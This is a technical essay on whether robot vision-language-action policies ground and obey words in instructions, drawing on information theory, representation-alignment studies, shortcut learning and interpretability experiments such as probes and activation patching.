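- Redundancy holds approximately. The first batch settles which side won, and the second nearly does, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits.

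Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so only coins with a bias between 0.47 and 0.53 are in doubt. They make up 6% of the possibilities, and each leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits. According to the theorem, the robot's latent determines the person's with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Someone who could read only "bias" in the robot would almost always know whether the person would say "mostly heads".

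The reverse doesn't hold, because "mostly heads" doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. It also doesn't mediate between the two batches, because if the first has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, which you couldn't predict from "mostly heads" alone. The bias itself almost meets both conditions, since the two batches give nearly the same estimate of it.

The example also depends on grouping the flips into large batches, because one can learn little about the bias from a single flip. Whether a word qualifies likewise depends on which observations one compares. The verdicts below are rough judgements, not calculations. The first row adapts Wentworth and Lorell's example of a gas at an even temperature, and the second adapts their picture of a bike whose colour is visible in every small patch.

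| Word | Two observations | Is either one enough? | Does it account for what they share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot" | Two spoonfuls of well-stirred soup | Yes | Nearly, if it includes the exact temperature |
| "Red" | Two patches of the mug's surface | Usually | Only together with the lighting, which affects both patches |
| "Mug" | Two large collections of mugs | Yes, each shows what mugs are generally like | Roughly |
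| "Clean enough" | The front and back of one mug | No, the back may be dirty, and people's standards differ | No |
| "Mine" | Two views of one mug | Not unless a name is on it | No |

Many words that describe stable, visible things could therefore pass, while words that depend on somebody's wishes, rights or standards probably fail.

The theorem's assumptions are hard for a robot to meet. A VLA outputs movements and doesn't have to predict what it will see, so it may never agree with a person about the observations. World-action models come closer to meeting the assumptions because they predict video. The robot that always reached left didn't need a latent that explained what two views of the mug have in common, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a robot that has discarded that information.

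Even when translation is possible, the theorem doesn't show how to do it, and anyone who wants to give a robot one of its own concepts as a goal would need the actual translation function. The theorem also doesn't resolve the problem Quine and Putnam raised. It can establish that the robot's latent contains the information behind a word, but not which of several interchangeable things the word refers to. For example, "bias towards heads" is one minus "bias towards tails", so the two carry exactly the same information and are equally good natural latents.

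### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola suggested that neural networks are converging on the same internal picture of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In their analogy, the training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world that casts them.

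Ramidi and Scharp explain the mathematics behind the idea. In a simplified world, every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. How strongly two events a and b go together is their *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose mugs and coffee each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 4%. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.4. In this world, images and descriptions give the same PMI. Certain training methods push a network to give each event a vector so that the inner product of two events' vectors matches their PMI. An image network and a text network would then end up with the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation.

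To test the idea on real models, the team counted shared neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe the procedure. A vision network processes a set of images and a language network processes their captions. For each image-caption pair i, the researchers find the k most similar images according to one network and the k most similar captions according to the other, and calculate the overlap:

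scoreᵢ = (number of pairs in both lists) / k

The average is 1 if the networks agree completely. Huh's team used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia with k = 10, and found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the team saw only "a very weak trend" on another measure, CKA. Researchers also disagree about what the networks would be converging on.

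### Can shared structure fix meaning?

If words and images have the same structure, that structure might explain how words get their meaning. Ramidi and Scharp take up an explanation by the philosopher Anders Søgaard. People use "mountain" and "trail" together because they come across mountains and trails together, so patterns in the world cause patterns in text. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that having the right patterns, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires. With a camera, the octopus on the telegraph cable could find the mapping between the camera's pictures and the castaways' words, and produce an image of a coconut without having seen one.

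Some experiments show that such mappings are possible. In a word-learning study by Aho and colleagues, a program that knew about 21 pairs of words and images matched two new words to two new images by comparing similarities. It was correct about 80% of the time, and about 90% when it knew 83 pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs and still labelled 51% of images correctly among ten categories, against 10% by chance.

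Structure can rule out Putnam's swap because the similarities stay fixed instead of changing to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both the words and the images have these similarities:

| | Coffee | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bowl | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If someone matches the word "mug" with pictures of bowls and "bowl" with pictures of mugs, the error is obvious, because the word "mug" is close to "coffee" but pictures of bowls are not close to pictures of coffee. If they also swap coffee and soup, the only sign of a mistake is that two similarity scores, 0.4 and 0.3, have traded places, and a little noise could hide that. Adding spoons, kettles and cereal makes such near-symmetries rarer, which fits Brett Roads and Bradley Love's finding that larger sets of concepts are easier to align.

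Ramidi and Scharp don't think that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. "Dragon" has almost the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, even though dragons don't exist. The structure may only reflect how humans experience the world, since humans made the data. That is hardly a drawback for someone instructing a robot, because the instructions also use human concepts, such as "mug".

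Landau and Keren raise a more serious objection. Alignment shows that two networks organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what the internal states are about. It doesn't distinguish a correct response to a mug from a mistaken response to a jar, and two networks that made the same mistakes would align perfectly. Ramidi and Scharp's octopus also has to already know what its own pictures show. Shared structure can carry reference from images to words, but something else must first establish what the images refer to.

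### Agreement that fades at close range

In 2026 several teams questioned how much structure vision and language networks share. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some measures of similarity rise with network size by chance alone. After they corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, although the networks were still similar in which items they placed close together.

Koepke and colleagues found that the remaining agreement between vision and language models is coarse. Among 1,024 picture-caption pairs, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include any picture of a vehicle, because there are no closer matches. Among millions of pairs, the nearest neighbours in the vision network may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language network may be captions about the same model of car. The shared-neighbour score for one vision model and one language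 model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores between two vision models or between two language models were far more stable. The vision-language score was also stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, keeping it at 1% of the total, so the broad categories match.

They also compared 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer come with better alignment to vision models. Longer captions improved alignment, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the similarities between images, the agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

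Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, go further and describe the two kinds of representation as "linearly unalignable". A *linear map* turns one network's vectors into another's by stretching, rotating and adding. They prove that a perfect one exists only if every relation of the following kind holds in both networks:

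if v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes), then w(zebra) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

To check this, they collected photographs for 746 concepts from a standard set of word analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. The right answer was among the top ten more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% for every vision model. Similarity scores also differed. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (0.97 on a scale up to 1), but the vision model's score for the images showed almost no similarity (−0.06).

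The proof concerns exact maps, but it doesn't exclude a linear map that memorises every concept, which is usually possible if the vectors have more dimensions than there are concepts. In practice, it matters more whether a map extends to concepts that were missing from its training. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by joining a vision network to a language model with 7 billion weights, after removing a few concepts such as "pizza" and "umbrella" from the paired training data. Each network had already learned these concepts separately. The combined model described one pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust". It named the removed concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data.

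They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they don't expect larger models to remove it. A caption that says only "green" doesn't record the shade, so no network can recover it from the caption.

### Cleaner captions and better pairs

Two replies appeared within weeks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the captions were the problem. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their alignment with vision was 0.46. With detailed captions that people had written for the purpose, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they shortened these captions to a tenth of their length. With good captions, the shared-neighbour score for vision and language exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. So the trend that Koepke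 and colleagues saw level off continues with better data. But Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results don't contradict the finding that the agreement is coarse.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, changed the training method instead. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar vectors to inputs that its makers have paired, while a further rule keeps all the vectors from becoming the same. Balestriero and LeCun prove that an image JEPA and a text JEPA learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both are trained on inputs paired according to the same relations between scenes. The proof assumes that every image and every text fully determines the scene it comes from, which a real caption never does.

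In the experiment, the text JEPA learned from texts about 940 million web images, without seeing the images. It learned by pairing different texts about the same image. With 109 million weights, it scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia pairs. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. A network of the JEPA's size that learned from the same texts by predicting the next word scored 0.111. With no image-text pairs to guide the matching, the JEPA labelled 86% of images correctly when there were ten categories. With 100 categories, the right label was in its top five 64% of the time.

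Most of the texts came from a captioning program that uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so the captions may have carried information about how images and words correspond. The pairing also gives the network a kind of information that next-word prediction lacks, namely that two texts describe the same scene. Another training run, with a different setting, reached only 0.121.

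### What structure leaves to interaction

Shared structure can often pick out the right one of ten broad categories without any labelled examples, so it should help to separate mugs from shelves. It is much less reliable for distinctions within a category, such as mugs, cups and beakers, which are common in household instructions. A VLA doesn't have to rely on structure alone, because its training also pairs images with captions and recordings with instructions. The missing pizzas suggest that the model learns much of the mapping between words and internal states from these pairs, separately for each concept.

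According to Landau and Keren, the content of a state also depends on the parts of the network that use it and on how it contributes to success or failure. We could find out whether a pattern for the mug or one for the left side of the table guides the left-reaching robot's arm by moving the mug, but not by comparing the robot's network with others.

Interaction can also give a state new content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea considered a creature that came into being by accident and so had no history of learning. He thought its internal states would start to represent things once it acted, got feedback and settled into patterns that worked. If a robot's states don't quite fit the things in a new kitchen, they could come to represent those things in the same way.

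Even then, some of the choice remains open. The robot's behavior can't show whether its "mug" means mugs or Putnam's swapped counterpart, but its owner has no reason to care, because both lead to the same actions. Whether "mug" includes a steel tumbler does matter, because it affects which objects end up on the shelf. The answer depends on what the person giving the instruction wants, so neither the structure of the world nor that of the network can settle it.

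## How much of an instruction reaches the robot's actions

Whatever "mug" refers to inside a robot, the word is useful to the robot's owner only if it affects what the arm does. We can measure this effect with Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication by treating the robot's policy as a channel, with the person's instruction as its input and the robot's action as its output. Suppose an observer can see the table and the robot but can't hear the person. The more reliably the observer can infer the instruction from the action, the more of the instruction has reached the action.

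### Measuring an instruction in bits

Shannon called the amount of uncertainty about something its *entropy*, H, and measured it in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the mug and the bowl are on the table, and the robot may have to put either one on the shelf or in the sink. If these four tasks are equally likely, H is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions ("Is it the mug?" and "Is it the shelf?") are enough to identify the task the person wants.

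The observer can already see the scene, so what matters is the uncertainty that remains after looking at it, H(instruction | scene). *Conditional mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty that the action removes:

I(instruction; action | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | scene, action)

The last term can't be negative, which gives an upper bound:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

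With four equally likely tasks, a policy that always follows the instruction transmits all 2 bits, and one that always puts the mug on the shelf transmits none. A policy that follows the instruction 70% of the time, and otherwise does one of the other three tasks at random, transmits 0.64 bits. But a policy that always swaps the mug and the bowl also transmits 2 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the instruction from the robot's actions every time. Mutual information therefore measures how much the instruction affects the robot's actions, but not whether those actions are correct. GR00T's tendency to move down when the instruction contains "red" would not lower the figure.

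### When the scene gives the task away

People who record training data usually set up a scene for one task and repeat that task many times. Suppose 97% of the recordings at this table show the mug going to the shelf, and each of the other three tasks accounts for 1%. The instruction then has far less to settle:

H = 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.24 bits

A policy that ignores language and always puts the mug on the shelf is right 97% of the time in training, but 25% of the time on a test that gives all four instructions equally often.

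The bound also shows how little such a policy would gain by learning the words. Suppose training penalises a policy, in bits, for giving the demonstrator's choice a low probability. The best policy that ignores instructions has an average penalty of 0.24 bits, and one that always follows them perfectly has none. This difference would be 2 bits if the recordings were balanced, and zero if they all showed the same task. A *shortcut* is a regularity in the training data, such as "this table means mug to shelf", that lets a model succeed without using the instruction as intended.

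In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on images alone to find out how well a robot can perform using shortcuts. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same network trained with them. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO's four suites. The table shows the results alongside the entropy that Guo and colleagues calculated for each suite.

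| LIBERO suite | Bits left for the instruction | Success when trained with instructions | Success when trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 0 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 0.20 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 3.32 | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy without instructions can only guess which one to do, and 9.8% is about what guessing gives. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a similar collapse on the Goal suite for another kind of policy. On other tests, where each scene identifies its task, removing the language input raised success by about 2.7 percentage points.

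Lian and colleagues also trained policies on recordings of real robots in varied surroundings. The average training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The researchers call these errors comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one trained with them succeeded 55.2% of the time, so it had evidently learned something from the instructions. All three experiments show how well a robot can do without language, but they don't show that a policy trained with language ignores it.

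### Rewarding what the scene can't predict

LangForce is also the name of a training method that Lian and colleagues designed to counter the shortcut. It starts from Bayes' rule, which they rearrange as

π(action | scene, instruction) / p(action | scene) = p(instruction | scene, action) / p(instruction | scene)

The left side is an action's probability given both the scene and the instruction, divided by its probability given the scene alone. In the lopsided example, "put the mug on the shelf" raises the probability of the usual action from 0.97 to 1, a gain of 0.04 bits. "Put the bowl in the sink" raises the probability of an unusual action from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 6.6 bits. A method that rewards the logarithm of this ratio therefore gives most weight to cases where the instruction calls for an action that is unlikely given the scene alone.

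In the network, 64 additional tokens collect information for the action module, which receives nothing else. Each token can draw only on what precedes it. In one pass they come before the instruction and have access only to the image, while in the other they come after it and have access to both. Training then minimises

0.7 × (action error with the instruction) + 0.3 × (action error without it) − 0.1 × (log ratio)

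The program calculates the ratio by comparing how well the network predicts the instruction from the image plus the extra tokens with how well it does so from the image alone. The tokens stand in for the action, but in this pass they have received only the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The program's ratio is therefore only a loose substitute for the one in the formula.

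The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in the unfamiliar simulated scenes and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. A real arm picking up one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. But with the ratio term switched off, success in the unfamiliar simulated scenes was still 61.3%, so more than half of the gain there came from the rest of the design.

Lian and colleagues also found that on the Goal suite their network was worse than the ordinary one at predicting the instruction from the image, with a perplexity of 12,965 instead of 4,964. They take this as a sign that their network preserved the scene's ambiguity. But the suite has only ten instructions, and a model that knew them and chose among them equally would have a perplexity below ten. Both figures are far higher than that, so they mostly show that neither network predicted the sentences well.

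Tests by other teams were less favourable. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared LangForce with π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, LangForce averaged 21% over the four suites and π0.5 about 1%. When the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce averaged 7% and π0.5 21%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the method made the policy rely on words at the expense of the camera images. On the RoboFollow tasks about object properties, Guo and colleagues found that LangForce went for the right target 65% of the time in familiar scenes, 6% after the objects had moved, and never when the wording was also new. The ordinary version of the same network did at least as well at every level.

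### What a policy can do without an incentive

Lian and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if the scene fully determines the task, a model cannot learn any further dependence of actions on instructions. Their bound doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it describes the training data, in which each scene came with only one instruction. Those data are equally compatible with a policy that would follow a different instruction in the same scene and one that would ignore it, and most VLAs have already learned a great deal about language before they are trained on such data.

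Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found mixed evidence on whether policies depend on the instruction. They took policies trained normally on LIBERO and removed the instruction only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA with 7 billion weights, still succeeded 83.2% of the time on the Spatial suite and 98.2% on the Object suite. π0 fell from 96.8% to 28.0% on Spatial and from 98.8% to 26.8% on Object. π0 therefore depended on the instruction even though it adds 0 bits of information in both suites, but some of the decline may have come from the unfamiliar blank input.

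They also built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 *instruction swaps*, which change the instruction but keep the scene fixed to test whether the behaviour changes accordingly. When given a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, π0.5 completed it 13.2% of the time and carried out the scene's usual task 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%. In the same kind of test, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that every policy mostly picked up the usual object, even though its internal states contained information about the requested one.

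The failures depended on what else was on the table. For one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up and repeated the new instructions. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%. Having fewer objects to choose from may explain part of the improvement, but the robot must also have had much of the necessary skill already. On a real table, π0.5 picked up a Rubik's Cube in five of ten attempts and a toy basketball in six, although neither object had appeared in the recordings used for its final training.

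Xu and colleagues got better results from the same kind of data by changing the order of training. Their method first trains the action module on images and movements without instructions, keeping the vision-language part fixed, and then adds the instructions. They argue that an action module starting from random weights learns shortcuts and disrupts the language part when the two train together, and that one already trained to produce movements does less damage. In a real-world test with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, their policy succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, compared with 16 for π0.5.

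Training data in which instructions carry a lot of information doesn't guarantee good instruction following either. In the RoboFollow scenes that serve 16 tasks, the instruction has to supply 4 bits to identify the task. Guo and colleagues found that π0.5 chose correctly 92% of the time in familiar layouts but only about 15% of the time with an empty instruction, so it was clearly using the words. Yet moving the objects or recombining the words sharply reduced its accuracy, as described earlier. To extract all 4 bits, a policy has to tell the 16 sentences apart, but it can do this by memorising one movement for each, without learning what "left" or "red" means. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) similarly observes that language serves mainly as a task identifier in most of the policies it reviews.

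### Giving each scene more than one instruction

Lian and colleagues call better data the fundamental solution, and recommend recording scenes in which several tasks are possible. The objects' positions should also vary between recordings, or the robot may learn to associate each instruction with a location.

New recordings are expensive, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates alternative examples from existing recordings. In one case, a mobile robot had turned right towards a hallway. A vision-language model receives the image from just before the turn and proposes another action the robot could have taken, such as going to a door on the left, along with a simple command, "turn left". A second policy, trained only on such simple commands, supplies the movement. The training set then contains two instructions for the same image, each paired with a different action.

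Glossop and colleagues justify this with a *lower* bound. If c is the simple command, then

I(instruction; action | scene) ≥ H(c | scene) − H(c | scene, instruction)

The first term grows as the same scene appears with more commands, and the second shrinks to zero if each instruction implies exactly one command. Four equally common commands at a junction would then guarantee 2 bits.

Human judges rated only about 70% of the generated instructions as accurate, and some of the generated movements would probably have caused collisions. Even so, success in real-world navigation rose by 27%, apparently in percentage points, since Glossop and colleagues also say that it roughly doubled. As the theory predicts, the method doubled a robot arm's success when other objects on the table made the task ambiguous, and made little difference when they didn't.

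*How to Instruct Your Robot* instead attaches a detailed caption to each frame of a recording. These captions can link words to shorter movements, but each image is still paired with only one action.

### Subtracting the habit

Engineers can also strengthen an instruction while the robot is running. The technique, *classifier-free guidance*, comes from image generators. *ACG* (2025) gives the version for robots:

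guided policy ∝ π(action | scene, instruction) × [π(action | scene, instruction) / π(action | scene)]^λ

The bracket contains the same ratio that LangForce rewards in training. A larger λ favours actions that the instruction makes more probable. Fang and colleagues apply a simpler version directly to the movements:

guided movement = movement without instruction + ω × (movement with instruction − movement without instruction)

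Suppose the usual mug is 10 cm to the left of the hand and the bowl is 10 cm to the right. Without an instruction, the policy moves the hand 10 cm left. With the instruction to take the bowl, it moves the hand 2 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 8 cm to the right. Multiplying this shift by ω = 1.5 moves the hand 2 cm right. With ω = 3, the hand moves 14 cm right and overshoots the bowl.

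Fang and colleagues had the best results when a second policy, trained on images alone, supplied the movement without an instruction. On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it carried out the usual task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The second change is much larger, so guidance often stopped the robot from doing the usual task without getting it to do the requested one. In trials on a real arm, success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average, but the results varied. When told to take the left one of three identical cups, π0.5 went for the familiar middle cup in eight of ten attempts, and with guidance it still did so in seven. The second policy nearly doubled the memory required.

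Guo and colleagues found that guidance with ω = 1.5 lowered π0.5's score for choosing correctly in familiar scenes from 93.6% to 43.6%. They point out that when a scene has many possible tasks, a policy without an instruction has no single habit to subtract. Its movement is a guess among those tasks, so the difference between its movements with and without the instruction is mostly noise. The newer *CogACT2* (2026) reports small gains from guidance, from 61.8% to 63.2% on altered LIBERO tasks and from 70.7% to 74.0% on another benchmark when scenes varied more than in training. Guidance seems to help most when the training data have created one strong habit.

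Fang and colleagues also combined guidance with additional recordings on the real arm. They used two scenes, each with one usual task, which had 20 recordings, and two alternative tasks. The table shows the total results for the four alternative tasks. The entropies are calculated with the formula for H.

| Recordings of each alternative | Bits left for the instruction | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
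|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Guidance helped at every level, but two recordings of each alternative task helped far more than guidance alone. The recordings also gave the robot practice at the movements, so the information they added explains only part of the improvement. Even with these recordings included, 20 of every 24 recordings in a scene showed the usual task.

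## When a robot represents an instruction but does not act on it

When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions in familiar scenes, it completed the new task 13% of the time. That figure doesn't show why the other 87% of attempts failed. The network may not have represented the new words in a usable form, or it may have represented them while the arm repeated a motion learned in training. For example, a robot whose training recordings at one table mostly show the red mug going to the shelf might still reach for the mug when its owner says "put the blue bowl on the shelf", even if its network represents the new instruction.

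| Property | What it means in this case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The arm moves differently than it would for "put the red mug on the shelf" | Change the words and compare the movements |
| Decodability | A classifier can tell from the internal states that the instruction named the bowl | Train a probe |
| Control | The arm takes the bowl, and would take the mug if the instruction named the mug | Swap the instruction and record which object the arm takes |

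An arm that wavers on its way to the mug is sensitive to the word "bowl", but the word doesn't control it. Decodability doesn't guarantee control either. The words can affect the arm only through the internal states, so

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ I(instruction; internal states | scene)

A policy can't obey an instruction that is missing from its internal states, but the states may contain an instruction that the arm disobeys.

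### What a probe can read

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read specific information from internal states. *Encoded but Not in Control* compares what probes can read with what the arm does. The simulated tests used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite. Each scene has six grocery items, and its recordings show one of them, such as the ketchup, going into a basket. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name each of the other five items in turn, as in "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". All the items appear in the training recordings. The researchers also set up six real scenes with six objects each.

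The tests covered two VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA). The table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm made a committed attempt at an item and the percentage in which it completed the task with that item.

| Policy | Tried for named item | Succeeded with it | Tried for usual item | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
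| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

For the probes, the researchers averaged the internal states of the two VLAs at the positions of the instruction's words, which gives one list of numbers, x. For each item c, the probe computes

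score(c) = w꜀ · x + b꜀

and picks the item with the highest score. Training sets the probe's weights w and b and leaves the policy alone. On examples held back from training, the probes identified the named item almost perfectly, where guessing among the ten items would give 10%.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the word "milk" enters the network at one of the positions the probe reads, and the probe could detect it there even if no later part of the network used it. A representation has to carry information that the system can use, and the probe shows only that the information is present. The probe's result does rule out that the network had lost the information about which item the instruction named.

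The policies were sensitive to language, even though a sensible request for the milk failed to redirect them. When the researchers replaced the nouns with random ones, π0.5's success at the usual task in the Object suite hardly changed, from 98.2% to 96.6%. With a whole random sentence, like "The rusty umbrella is resting next to the pizza", it fell to 64.9%. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, random nouns reduced success from 98.0% to 81.5% and random sentences reduced it to 11.7%.

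*Encoded but Not in Control* offers two clues about the gap but does not claim to have found its cause. The first is that the instruction's tokens supplied only 26% to 28% of what π0.5's action module took in through attention on LIBERO, and about 10% on the real robot. The paper calls this weak, but a quarter of the total is a lot per token, since an instruction has perhaps a dozen tokens and the camera images have hundreds of patches. The second clue is a change during π0.5's final training on LIBERO. Before that training, internal states for instructions that named the same item were similar across scenes. Afterwards, states in the middle layers grouped by scene instead.

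### Copying states between runs

A probe only reads a network's internal state, so it can't show whether the policy uses the information the probe detects. *Activation patching* tests this by changing that state. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and checks whether the robot's movement changes in the recipient run.

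Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, copied internal states from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient) in π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. In one recipient run, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction names the apple. In the donor run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction names the banana, so the robot reaches left in both runs. If the copied state specifies an object, the robot in the recipient run should turn right, towards the banana. If the state specifies a location, the robot should keep reaching left.

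States at the noun in the early layers turned the hand to the right. States at text positions in later layers had almost no effect in this comparison, but they redirected the hand when the donor's target was in a different place. Between the early and later layers, the network had converted the object's name into a location. The action module reads that location through only one to three neighbouring layers. A version of MolmoBot rebuilt with only 3 of the 36 connections between its language part and action module succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original.

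They measured the effect of a patch by comparing planned paths of the hand, written τ:

E = (τ_patched − τ_original) · (τ_swapped − τ_original) / ‖τ_swapped − τ_original‖²

τ_swapped is the path the policy plans when the instruction itself names the other object. If changing the instruction moves the path 10 cm to the right and the patch moves it 7 cm to the right, E is 0.7. But if changing the instruction moves the path only 1 cm, a patch that moves it 0.7 cm also gives an E of 0.7, even though the hand may still close on the usual object. E therefore locates the instruction's influence but does not measure how often the robot obeys. The experiment also patches only the first moment of each episode and uses only 13 pairs of objects.

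Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, replaced the states that π0.5's action module reads with states from another task at every step of a run. The hand ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 runs without the change. For GR00T N1.7 the figure was 121 of 200. No run completed the other task, probably because the copied states also contained a picture of the other scene in place of the robot's live view. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that the words alone redirected the hand. When the researchers kept the picture and changed only the instruction, the resulting shift in movement lined up better with the new task's recorded path than with those of other tasks (0.44 against 0.18, where 1 means the same direction).

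Patching can also repair a run with a damaged instruction by restoring a correct state. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) damaged instructions in five ways at 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings and looked for the layers of the action module where restoring the correct state made a difference.

| Change | Example | Effect in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 |
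|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | Small |
| More general word | "apple" becomes "fruit" | Small |
| Opposite direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" | Large, especially in early layers |
| Object missing from the scene | "mug" becomes "umbrella" | Small |
| Empty instruction | No words at all | Large |

Replacing a word with a synonym should have little effect on the policy's predictions. Naming an absent object should have a large effect if the policy uses the noun to find something in the picture, but in GR00T it had about the same effect as a synonym. The strong response to changed directions is harder to interpret because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the movement recorded for the original instruction. A robot that correctly switched to the right-hand plate would count as wrong, just like one that moved at random. The researchers note that their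 results show that language influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly.

Their map of the layers is also more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. To cover every layer, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients and needs less computation than real patching. Its estimates correlated with the effects of real patches at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, and for directions in π0.5 they had the wrong sign.

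### Blocking a route

*Attention masking* leaves the inputs unchanged but stops chosen positions from attending to others. If the robot then fails, it seems to have needed the blocked connection. In π0.5, the action module can get the instruction directly from the words, or indirectly from image patches that already contain information from the words.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked these links on the standard LIBERO tasks. Without direct access to the words, π0.5 still succeeded at least 96.5% of the time on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. When they instead stopped the words and the image patches from exchanging information, success on Goal fell from 96.0% to 11.5%. So π0.5 needs the words when the scene doesn't determine the task, and it appears to use them mainly through the image.

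Such drops need careful interpretation. On the Long suite, blocking the exchange reduced success from 93.5% to 0%, and blocking direct access reduced it to 39.0%. Blocking both, which should remove the instruction altogether, reduced it only to 71.5%. Blocking can evidently do damage beyond removing the instruction, perhaps because the action module then receives words in a form that was absent from its training.

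In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar cuts after moving the target. They used five tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO in which the named object has swapped places with another. The table shows where π0.5's gripper first closed in 200 runs.

| What they blocked | Closed on the named object | Closed at its old location | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
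| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| The route through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| The direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count for the named object excludes two tasks in which the object landed where other tasks keep their targets, because the arm might have been repeating a movement from those tasks. The third row therefore has more completed tasks than closes on the object.

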